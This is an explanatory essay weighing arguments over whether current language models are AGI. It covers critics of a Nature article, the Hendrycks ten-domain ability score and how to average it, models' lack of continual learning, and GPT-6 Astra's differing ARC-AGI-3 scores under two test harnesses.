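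A stronger reply is that a trained model can learn some things from very few examples. A commenter at Leiter Reports points to "induction heads", small circuits that Anthropic's researchers found inside language models. When a word recurs in a text, the circuit locates its earlier occurrence and predicts whatever followed it then. If a story gives a character an invented first name and surname, the model can supply the surname the next time the first name appears, even though the pair was not in its training data. This is a very simple kind of learning from one example, and the model does not retain it for the next conversation.

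### Hallucination

One objection is that language models hallucinate, meaning they sometimes state falsehoods confidently. Chen and colleagues reply that hallucination is becoming rarer, and that making errors doesn't rule out intelligence, because humans also have false memories and cognitive biases, often with full confidence.

That answers the demand for perfection, but a better form of the objection is about the kind of errors models make. Elisa Freschi, at Daily Nous, argues that a model picks the wrong statistical correlate rather than hallucinating, so it can make mistakes no person would make. Another commenter there adds that a model's errors are unpredictable, while a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her answers are likely to be weak.

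This second complaint is about calibration, or how well a speaker's confidence matches the chance of being right. Suppose two advisers each give 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong. The first says she is unsure about 20 answers, which include 8 of the errors, so a client who checks those 20 will miss only 2 errors. The second sounds equally sure throughout, so a client who checks 20 answers at random will find 2 errors on average and miss 8. The first adviser is therefore safer to rely on, although both are equally accurate.

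Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) claim in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that language models are inherently badly calibrated. They argue that a model has no internal difference between a true continuation and a false one, because it draws both from the same probability distribution. On this view, a model normally produces ungrounded text, which happens to be true when the statistics match the facts. But a model can give a true sentence a higher probability than a false one, and experiments are needed to find out whether it also represents the difference internally. Researchers trying to build lie detectors for AI are looking for such a difference. A commenter at Leiter Reports says these detectors are not very reliable yet, so the question is still open.

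### Whether it matters how a system came about

Chen and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to their critics, so this section relies on the article for their side. In the most careful criticism, published at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin disputes steps 4 and 5.

Maudlin says that inferring intelligence from behaviour is an inference to the best explanation. We consider what could have produced the behaviour and accept the explanation that best accounts for everything we know. We know that other people have brains like ours and no hidden telephone. We also know that engineers built the language model and that it never grew up or went to school. He thinks that taking this into account is not bias, because a good inference uses all the relevant evidence.

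As with chess, likelihood ratios show how the same behaviour can justify different conclusions. Here the behaviour is a good answer to a hard legal question. Both rows use invented figures and start from even odds that the subject is generally intelligent.

| Subject | Probability of a good answer with general intelligence | Probability without it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of general intelligence afterwards |
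|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided person | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | 99% |
| Language model | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 75% |

A model without general intelligence might answer legal questions well fairly often, because its training text contains so many legal answers, while a person without it would hardly ever do so. Maudlin is therefore right that the same behaviour in a person and a model need not lead to the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues are correct that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, but that is partly because weaker evidence is enough for people.

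The same reasoning also limits his point, because a system's successes still count as evidence when we know its origin, though they count for less. If the model solves a problem unlike anything in its training, the 0.3 might fall to 0.03, and the ratio would rise to 30. Chen and colleagues could accept Maudlin's rule and answer that models have now solved many such problems.

Maudlin would not accept this. When a commenter asked whether very good output could ever be enough by itself, he answered no, because a gigantic look-up table could produce it without intelligence. He added that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good output without being larger than the universe. But that assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the question under dispute.

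He compares the case to judging whether fruit in a shop was grown. A quick look is normally enough, but not if we know that people have been making convincing imitations. The comparison shows where the two sides differ. A perfect copy of an apple assembled in a laboratory would not be grown, because "grown" describes its origin, but it would be just as nourishing as the original. Chen and colleagues treat intelligence like nourishment, for which origin is at most a clue. Maudlin also calls origin a clue, but he sometimes treats it as more than that, as when he says we should credit others with intelligence only if they do something appropriately similar to what we do.

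Maudlin would find the inference much more plausible for a silicon-based alien, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. Closer To Truth similarly says that if an alien species wrote epic poetry and built cities, we should credit it with consciousness "absent some special reason to think otherwise". A language model's training on human writing is such a reason for some kinds of behaviour. A model that writes movingly about grief may only be imitating people who felt it. This suspicion is weaker for mathematics, because imitating the style of a proof doesn't make the proof valid.

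### Whether the mechanism already explains the behaviour

Another critic, Vannacci (2026), argues in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat people and models as two black boxes that we judge by their outputs. We formed the concept of intelligence from human beings, he says, and we don't fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour. But we do know that language models work by statistical optimisation of next-word prediction. He thinks this principle is enough to explain their behaviour, so we don't need to attribute intelligence to them. To establish AGI, in his view, one would need evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

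No computer could ever provide such evidence, because a program's code, parameters and inputs fully account for whatever it does. Vannacci says that he doesn't consider AGI impossible in principle, but his condition rules it out for every machine whose workings its makers know. Applied to people, the condition would imply that nobody had ever been intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained every human action through the firing of neurons. We would instead conclude that they had found out how intelligence works.

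The principle also explains less than he suggests. A weak model from years ago and a current one both predict the next word, but only the current one can solve olympiad problems, so a description that fits both can't explain the difference. Leon Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful", and that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Engineers know the training procedure and the arithmetic, but mostly don't know what methods the trained network has learned.

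Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe text generation more precisely, as a random walk on a graph whose nodes are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes the probability of every possible next word given the text so far, picks one, and moves to it. The researchers conclude that what looks like a judgement is only the endpoint of such a walk.

The description is accurate, but it would fit any writer. Whoever or whatever produces a text, the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

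P(*w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ) = P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

This is a rule of probability and also holds for a lawyer drafting a contract. It can't show that the writer has no beliefs, because it leaves out how the writer arrives at the probabilities. Quattrociocchi and colleagues address that separately, arguing that a model derives its probabilities from text alone, without perceiving the world or caring about the outcome. That argument requires evidence about models rather than the mathematics of the walk.

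### "Statistical approximation is not general intelligence"

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and the psychologist Gary Marcus replied in Nature with another letter, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. A longer version, which Marcus published as *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, makes three main criticisms.

They first accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. The original meaning, they say, was robust and flexible competence across many environments, including new ones. They cite a formal definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, which measures the intelligence of an agent π as

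Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V is the agent's expected reward in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the environment, so simple environments count for more. An agent scores highly by doing well in many different environments.

This supports their emphasis on breadth and novelty. But the formula has no cut-off above which an agent is "general", and nobody can calculate it exactly because K is uncomputable. It also depends only on the rewards an agent earns, so it is a definition based on behaviour. That fits badly with their next criticism, that such definitions are insufficient because different processes can produce the same output.

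Their first example of this is a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even in pictures they had never seen. Nobody concluded that pigeons reason flexibly. The comparison supports caution about drawing conclusions from success at a single task, but pigeons fail at almost everything else we might ask of them, and the argument in Nature rests on success in many domains at once.

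Their more recent example is harder to answer. In a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. They often reached the same verdicts, but they handled thin or conflicting evidence differently, which a benchmark that scored only the verdicts would have missed. People tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently even when told in the input that the evidence was uncertain.

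Marcus and his co-authors take the study as evidence that the underlying processes differ. Chen and colleagues could agree, since under step 3 general intelligence need not resemble ours. The models' overconfidence does count against them, because it would be a fault in anyone. The researchers found it by looking at more of the models' behaviour, so the study is a reason to improve behavioural tests rather than abandon them.

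The remaining objection is that benchmarks overstate what models can do, partly because developers train their models on similar questions. The letter's longer version cites medical research from 2025 in which models still answered accurately when key information was missing, but became unstable after small changes to the task. We might suspect that models which can answer without key information have already seen the answers. This weakens the evidence in the expert tier, which is largely results on exams and competitions. Marcus and his co-authors add that the models of early 2026 lacked persistent goals, struggled with long tasks, and depended on people to set up and correct their work. These are claims about particular abilities that newer models could disprove, and they are a better reason for denying AGI than the phrase "statistical approximation".

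They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. His forecast is about the economy, and Chen and colleagues have already said that profit is not part of intelligence.

### Defining intelligence

The philosopher Edward Feser objects that the article never properly says what intelligence is. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, published in Catholic World Report, he separates the metaphysical question of what it would be for AI to have intelligence from the epistemological question of how we could know. He accuses Chen and colleagues of begging the question. Step 4 is about how we know, and step 2 describes intelligence only as broad and deep ability. Someone who thinks intelligence also requires a grasp of meaning will say that step 2 assumes what Chen and colleagues needed to prove.

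Chen and colleagues work from clear cases, real and imaginary, instead of a strict definition, and try to find what the intelligent ones have in common. For example, humans have general intelligence, while a pocket calculator lacks it despite being superhuman at sums. This method is reasonable because, as one commenter at Leiter Reports notes, following Wittgenstein, we can recognise a game without being able to define "game".

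Humans have a wider range of abilities than calculators, but they are also alive, grew up among other people, and want things, so comparing the two can't show which of these differences makes a human intelligent. The article tries to separate the differences by imagining aliens without bodies and oracles without goals. But Story thinks the alien might not have *general* intelligence, and other critics don't accept the oracle. Because people disagree about the test cases too, the method can't settle their argument.

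Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, uses an example from law to show how much may depend on the definition. He says language models decide cases more like law students than like judges because they learn from written opinions. Judges sometimes decide for reasons of policy or politics that they leave out of their opinions, so the models never see them. A commenter replied that this would make the models ignorant rather than unintelligent. Both descriptions fit the facts. A bright student who had read only the opinions would make the same mistake, but she could later work in a court and learn about the unstated reasons.

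*Turing cycles*, a short response to the article, criticizes the question of whether AGI has arrived. It argues that human-level intelligence consists of many intertwined abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. It also points out that "AGI", unlike "general intelligence", suggests the robots of science fiction. A reader can accept that models have abilities as broad as many people's and still think "AGI" implies more than that.

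### The AAAI survey of March 2025

Chen and colleagues cite a survey in which most experts seem to disagree with them. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran it for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). According to TechSpot, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that adding more computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. The Decoder reports that 67% of respondents came from academia and 53% from North America, so the sample did not represent everyone who builds these systems.

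The survey asked about a method for reaching AGI in the future, while the Nature article is about whether existing systems already count, so an answer to one doesn't settle the other. For example, someone could believe that scaling has reached its limits and also that today's models are generally intelligent.

Most respondents probably didn't believe that the models of early 2025 were AGI, since a researcher who thought AGI had already arrived would hardly have called it an unlikely result of more scaling. But they may have had a more demanding definition of AGI in mind than step 2, and they answered before any model had reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad. Developers have also improved their models by means other than scaling, such as training them to reason through a problem before answering. Finding out whether experts reject the article's conclusion would require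 asking them whether a specific current model meets a stated definition of AGI.

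## The ten-part ability score and the question of long-term memory

*A Definition of AGI*, which 33 researchers published in October 2025, includes tests for checking whether a particular model meets its definition. Its authors include Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Gary Marcus, who later argued against the Nature article. They compare a machine with a well-educated adult by dividing the adult's mental abilities into ten domains worth 10% each and adding up the machine's scores. A total of 100% means AGI, and GPT-5 scored 57%.

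### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman described the link between people's scores on different mental tests. Others have since given many such tests to large groups and used a method called factor analysis to look for sets of tests whose scores rise and fall together. For example, if people who remember digits well usually remember words well too, but are no better than others at rotating shapes in their heads, the two memory tests probably draw on a shared ability.

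The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model arranges the results of about a century of this work in three layers. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) are in the middle, and narrow abilities such as recalling a short list are at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad and over 80 narrow abilities in a version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors. Almost all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow the model, at least implicitly.

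Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and movement because they want to measure the mind rather than the body. They also count storing long-term memories and retrieving them as two domains, although they are one domain in McGrew's list of 16. Splitting them greatly affects the result under some ways of adding up the score.

### The ten domains and the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
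|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind an abstract pattern | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person introduced two days ago | 0% | 0% |
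| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two nonsense words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Quickly find the largest number in a row | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain consists of smaller abilities worth a few points each. Some have a numerical pass mark. For example, a model gets two points for deduction if it solves 86% of a set of logic problems, matching human performance, and has not memorised them. Other abilities have only sample questions, and the tester has to judge the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that testers may arrive at different totals, but they prefer this approach to a fixed set of questions, which developers could train their models on.

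A full score requires more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Induction, or finding the rule behind a pattern, is worth four points, and a model gets all four only if it scores in the top 10% of a human population on a standard pattern test. The mathematics tasks include competition algebra and calculus with several variables, which many graduates can't do. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every domain. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that it had 57% of an ordinary graduate's abilities, since an ordinary graduate would not score 100% either.

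Memory storage accounts for only 10 of GPT-5's 43 missing points. The model also lost 7 on speed, 6 each on working memory, retrieval and vision, 4 on hearing, 3 on reasoning and 1 on knowledge. Whether speed belongs in the score is debatable. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's framework, leaves speed out of its ten faculties because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. GPT-5's total would still be only 60% without speed, and 51% if memory storage counted double and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80% equally.

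These scores are from 2025. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still used the 2025 figures. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a newer model could score higher overall only by improving in other domains, such as memory, vision, hearing and speed.

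### What an average hides

A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in memory storage would score 90%, which sounds very close to AGI. But if it started work at an accounting firm and a colleague explained that one client always dates its invoices a month late, the colleague would have to explain this again the next day. After a year, the system would have retained nothing about the firm. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same 90% score to warn against relying on the total, and recommend publishing the marks for every domain.

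The obvious alternative is to judge a system by its weakest domain:

| System | Mean | Lowest domain |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks in nine domains, zero in memory storage | 90% | 0% |
| 90% in every domain | 90% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% |

The mean alone doesn't distinguish the first system from the second, although only the second could learn the job. The lowest score does distinguish them, but by that measure GPT-5 is no better than GPT-4.

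Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise. He uses a family of averages, where *s*ᵢ is the score in domain *i* and *n* is the number of domains:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As *p* falls, weak domains count for more. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores, and when *p* is extremely negative the result is close to the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24% and GPT-4 a score of 7%.

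GPT-5's zero in memory storage would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth and gets 16%. A replacement a thousand times smaller would have given 8%. He notes that his final 24% is closer than the arithmetic mean to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on a difficult set of reasoning puzzles, but percentages on such different scales could be close by chance.

Strict averages also depend on how abilities are divided into domains. If memory storage and retrieval were a single domain, as in McGrew's list, GPT-5 would score 4 of 20 points in it, or 20%. Its lowest score would rise from 0% to 20%, and its geometric mean from 0% to 54%. The ordinary mean would rise only from 57% to 61%.

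A zero doesn't always rule out general intelligence, since a brilliant mathematician who has been deaf from birth might score close to zero for auditory processing. DeepMind's framework describes a system that scores above the human median in all ten of the framework's faculties, and even that much milder standard would exclude most people. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, one in 11 would.

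People who think a zero in memory storage disqualifies a system have to explain why a zero there matters more than a zero in another domain. Their best reason is that a lack of memory storage limits the other abilities over time. A deaf mathematician can keep learning mathematics, but a system that stores nothing can't get better at anything through its own experience.

### Why a model doesn't learn from its work

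A language model's abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage of training, a program compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, then changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. When people use the finished model, the computer uses the weights to calculate answers but does not change them, no matter how many conversations take place.

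Developers have several reasons to keep a model's weights fixed. Many customers use the same weights, so a model that learned one firm's secrets might reveal them to another. Training on new material can also damage older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. And if the weights changed every day, the developer's safety tests would no longer apply to the model people were using. A developer can train a new version later, but it won't normally include what a user explained to the old one.

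Windows Central's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman* reports that just before GPT-5's launch in August 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described it to journalists as "clearly a model that is generally intelligent", but still missing something important. One reason he gave for not calling it AGI was a big gap in its ability to learn, since it did not learn continuously from what it found once people were using it.

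### What long contexts, notes and retrieval can do

A model can still use new information within a conversation. Each time it replies, the harness gives it the earlier messages, so it can follow a rule the user explained ten messages ago if that message still fits in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. ARC-AGI-3 tests this kind of learning within a session.

A long context window can substitute for long-term memory for a while. An employee who reads and hears 20,000 words a day takes in roughly 26,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would fill a million-token window in about 38 working days. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this method takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

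A harness can also save notes and show them to the model in later sessions. Or it can search documents and give the model the relevant passages, which is called retrieval. Either would solve the problem with the late invoices. But notes contain only what somebody thought to write down, and a search finds only what matches the query. After a year, a good bookkeeper may notice that a set of accounts looks wrong before she can say why. That skill is hard to put into a note, just as people don't learn to drive from written instructions alone.

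The memory tests in *A Definition of AGI* exclude most of these aids. The tester has to start a new session and switch off external tools. In one task, the model meets several fictional people and answers questions about them after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. GPT-5's score of zero is therefore partly a result of the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues defend the rules by arguing that workarounds hide a weakness in the model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing the whole system with its built-in tools, since outsiders often can't separate the parts. The DeepMind researchers admit that this is odd, because a better harness then makes the same model count as more intelligent, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator.

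Testing the whole system seems right if the question is whether a machine that people use is AGI. But the memory tests would then be too easy, because most of them test recall, such as repeating a grocery list or an address from earlier in the day. A system could do that by looking the information up in a text file. Only one of the ten points is for learning a procedure, so a system with good notes might go from zero to nearly full marks in this domain without getting any better at learning a job. DeepMind's framework avoids this problem by treating learning and memory as separate faculties.

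A more fundamental solution would be to let experience change the model. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a small set of weights that the system keeps adjusting as it works. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and none worked this way. They kept nothing from one turn to the next, so the researchers had to supply the history of each game again at every turn. Progress on continual learning will also be hard to measure at first, because existing benchmarks for learning have large gaps, according to DeepMind's researchers.

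### The reply from amnesia

One reply to Altman's objection is that people with amnesia remain intelligent, so a system doesn't have to store new memories to be intelligent. After surgeons removed part of Henry Molaison's brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy, he could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but he could still hold a conversation and do well on intelligence tests.

This is a good reply to that claim, and it fits Chen and colleagues' view that uneven abilities are compatible with general intelligence. Molaison had spent 27 years learning before the operation, and a model has been through its training, so the comparison holds there too.

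The argument is less effective against the ten-part definition, which requires a machine to match a well-educated adult in every domain. Molaison was intelligent, but he couldn't have trained for a new profession or lived without help. He could still learn in some ways, though. When the psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, he improved from day to day although he didn't remember having done it before. A model with fixed weights doesn't improve with practice even in this way.

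### Whether human tests suit machines

*Position* (2025) argues that researchers shouldn't treat a model's score on a human test as equivalent to a person's until they show that the test measures the same thing in both. Psychologists check this when they use a test in a new language or culture. If a translated arithmetic test contains an unfamiliar word, for instance, a low score may reflect vocabulary rather than arithmetic skill.

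The study by Haznitrama and colleagues shows how a test can change in this way. In one game, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes known to be empty. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 on average, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the record, but several still scored near zero on a hard version with pictures. GPT-5's score in one version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the picture. The description contained no new information, so GPT-5's difficulty was in using the information already in the picture.

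A model's score can also depend on the test's format. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for adaptation, which they test with a card game whose sorting rule changes without warning. Haznitrama and colleagues made a version of the same game for models and found that models did better on it than on any of their other tests, with several scoring in the human range.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipate this criticism. They note that people's scores on reasoning tests predict their scores on other mental tests, but that this may not hold for AI, so they weight every domain equally. They use the human model as a list of things people can do, without assuming that machine abilities are related in the same way. Such a list is enough to establish a failure, because a system that can't remember yesterday's conversation has a real limitation, whatever the test measures in people. A high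 score would be harder to interpret, for the same reason that a model's pass on the bar exam is.

### A common factor in language models

Krakauer investigated whether models' abilities are related in the way people's are. He collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores were missing, so his main analysis uses the 19 models with complete scores on general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A single common factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, but this figure was inflated. To correct this, he also removed the trend over time and compared models from the same period.

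| Models | Number | Variation due to one factor |
|---|---|---|
| All with complete scores | 19 | 90% |
| The same, without the trend over time | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

A strong common factor remains after the correction. Ilić and Gignac had found one in a larger sample of 591 models, where it accounted for about 66% of the variation. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also describes a study of 29 models that found several factors. Krakauer thinks the factor weakened during 2024 because developers began to specialise. Seven models per period are too few to be confident of this, and his even lower figure of 64% for later models is based on only four.

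He also concludes that models trade one ability for another, because most of the correlations that remain after he removes the common factor are negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing the common factor would produce about this average even without any trade-off. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so the remainders of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. If one remainder is positive, the others must be negative on balance. With five benchmarks of similar variability, this forces the average correlation to about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

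Among the remainders, school arithmetic grouped with programming, and competition mathematics grouped with graduate science, although the ten-part score puts both kinds of mathematics in one domain. Machine abilities may therefore form different groups from human ones. But Krakauer's five benchmarks don't cover hearing, vision or memory between sessions, so they can't show whether the ten domains are the right ones for machines. Researchers would need scores in all ten domains for dozens of models to test that, but Hendrycks and colleagues have published them for only two.

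## GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: one model under several criteria

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Nobody had yet published a score for the model on the ten-part ability test proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues. Brockman was relying on a different criterion, as were most of the people who answered him.

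### What people said at and after the launch

Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but that he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes an account of the briefing from The New Stack, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". His position comes close to saying that we know AGI when we see it, since he named no test that Astra had passed to qualify.

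OpenAI's own launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model as the most intelligent in the world but doesn't call it AGI. Days earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, Sam Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term".

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, was less cautious. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* reports that he posted "AGI has arrived" and added that 400,000 GPUs (the chips that run AI models) were coming online next. But Business Standard notes that Huang had already said in March that he thought AGI had effectively arrived, and if he was right then, it arrived before Astra.

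Others thought Astra was impressive but too uneven to count as AGI. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, had argued for months that current systems are "jagged AGI", superhuman at some things and unreliable at others. Manolo Remiddi, also quoted in Entrepreneur, says AGI is the point at which "you can trust the output without checking". But companies pay auditors to check their accountants' work, so most accountants would not meet that standard either.

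Newer models had not resolved the question by December. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi reports that Mollick called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". On 1 December, Altman predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. In the remarks reported in Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), he didn't say whether AGI had arrived.

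### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

The most informative test of Astra uses Chollet's criterion, which is how efficiently a system learns new skills. Applying it means taking into account what the system already knew, how much it had practised, and how much the new task differs from what it had practised.

Suppose two players finish the same level of a new game, one after 50 moves and the other after 500. If they started with the same knowledge, the first player learned more efficiently. But if the first player had spent the previous month playing very similar games, we could infer little about intelligence from the comparison.

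ARC Prize, the non-profit organisation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, builds a definition of AGI on this idea. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, AGI is the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The third version of its test, ARC-AGI-3, measures this with simple turn-based games that the player has never seen:

1. The player sees the first screen, with no instructions and no stated goal. A language model receives the screen as text.
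2. It tries actions to find out what they do.
3. It works out the rules well enough to predict what will happen next.
4. It infers what counts as winning, with very little feedback.
5. It plans a route to that goal and changes the plan if something unexpected happens.

The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model that tries every possibility may finish, but it will use far more actions than a person and score badly.

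ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Both figures can be right if at least one person has solved each game but individual testers often gave up or used more actions than the baseline.

### Two harnesses and two scores

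Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on a set of games that ARC Prize does not publish. The harnesses differ mainly in what information the model still has when it makes its next move.

In the Standard harness, the model keeps the notes it chooses to write but loses the private reasoning behind them. OpenAI examined the official harness in July while testing an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game again at every turn. The oldest messages also disappeared once the history passed 175,000 characters.

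The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves its private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation grows too long, a summary replaces the earlier parts, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts:

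| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. This is a little puzzling if preserved reasoning explains the gap, since a model set to no reasoning effort presumably produces little reasoning to preserve. Keeping more of the conversation may matter more. ARC Prize hasn't published a test that separates the two features.

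The table also explains a discrepancy in the launch figures. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites a Fortune report that a draft for journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6%, which became 99.9% on the live page. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed the change to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the highest score. But both scores appear in ARC Prize's results, at maximum and at high effort, and OpenAI states that it reports the best score at any effort. Choosing the best of six runs raises the reported score slightly, but even Astra's worst run in the adapter scored 96.7%.

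Press reports also combined the 99.9% score with a finding from the other run, in which Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort in the adapter. In that run, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after a model could finish the games.

People remain much cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the $18,817 it spent on Astra's best run would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts. An employer would care about this difference in cost, but it doesn't count against Astra under Chollet's definition, which concerns experience rather than money.

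### Which score is the model's

ARC Prize considers the Standard score the fair way to compare models, because every developer's model gets the same simple interface. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, but the model has to decide what to write down.

OpenAI defends the other score by arguing that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in its own products, so discarding the reasoning after each move tests the model in a condition that ordinary users seldom encounter. OpenAI also says the two settings it changed do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

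The adapter also makes the comparison with the human testers fairer, because they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs, and it built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. The human testers could not do this, since they had no way to run code and not even a scratch pad.

A good harness doesn't make the model irrelevant. OpenAI's launch table puts Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol, which TNW rightly calls a comparison between different tests. The figures that are easier to compare still show a large improvement:

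| Model | Games | Standard or official harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unpublished | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unpublished | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Sol had much the same help as Astra but scored only 38.3%, on games that seem to have been easier for it. TNW's headline therefore overstates the harness's role by crediting it and not the model.

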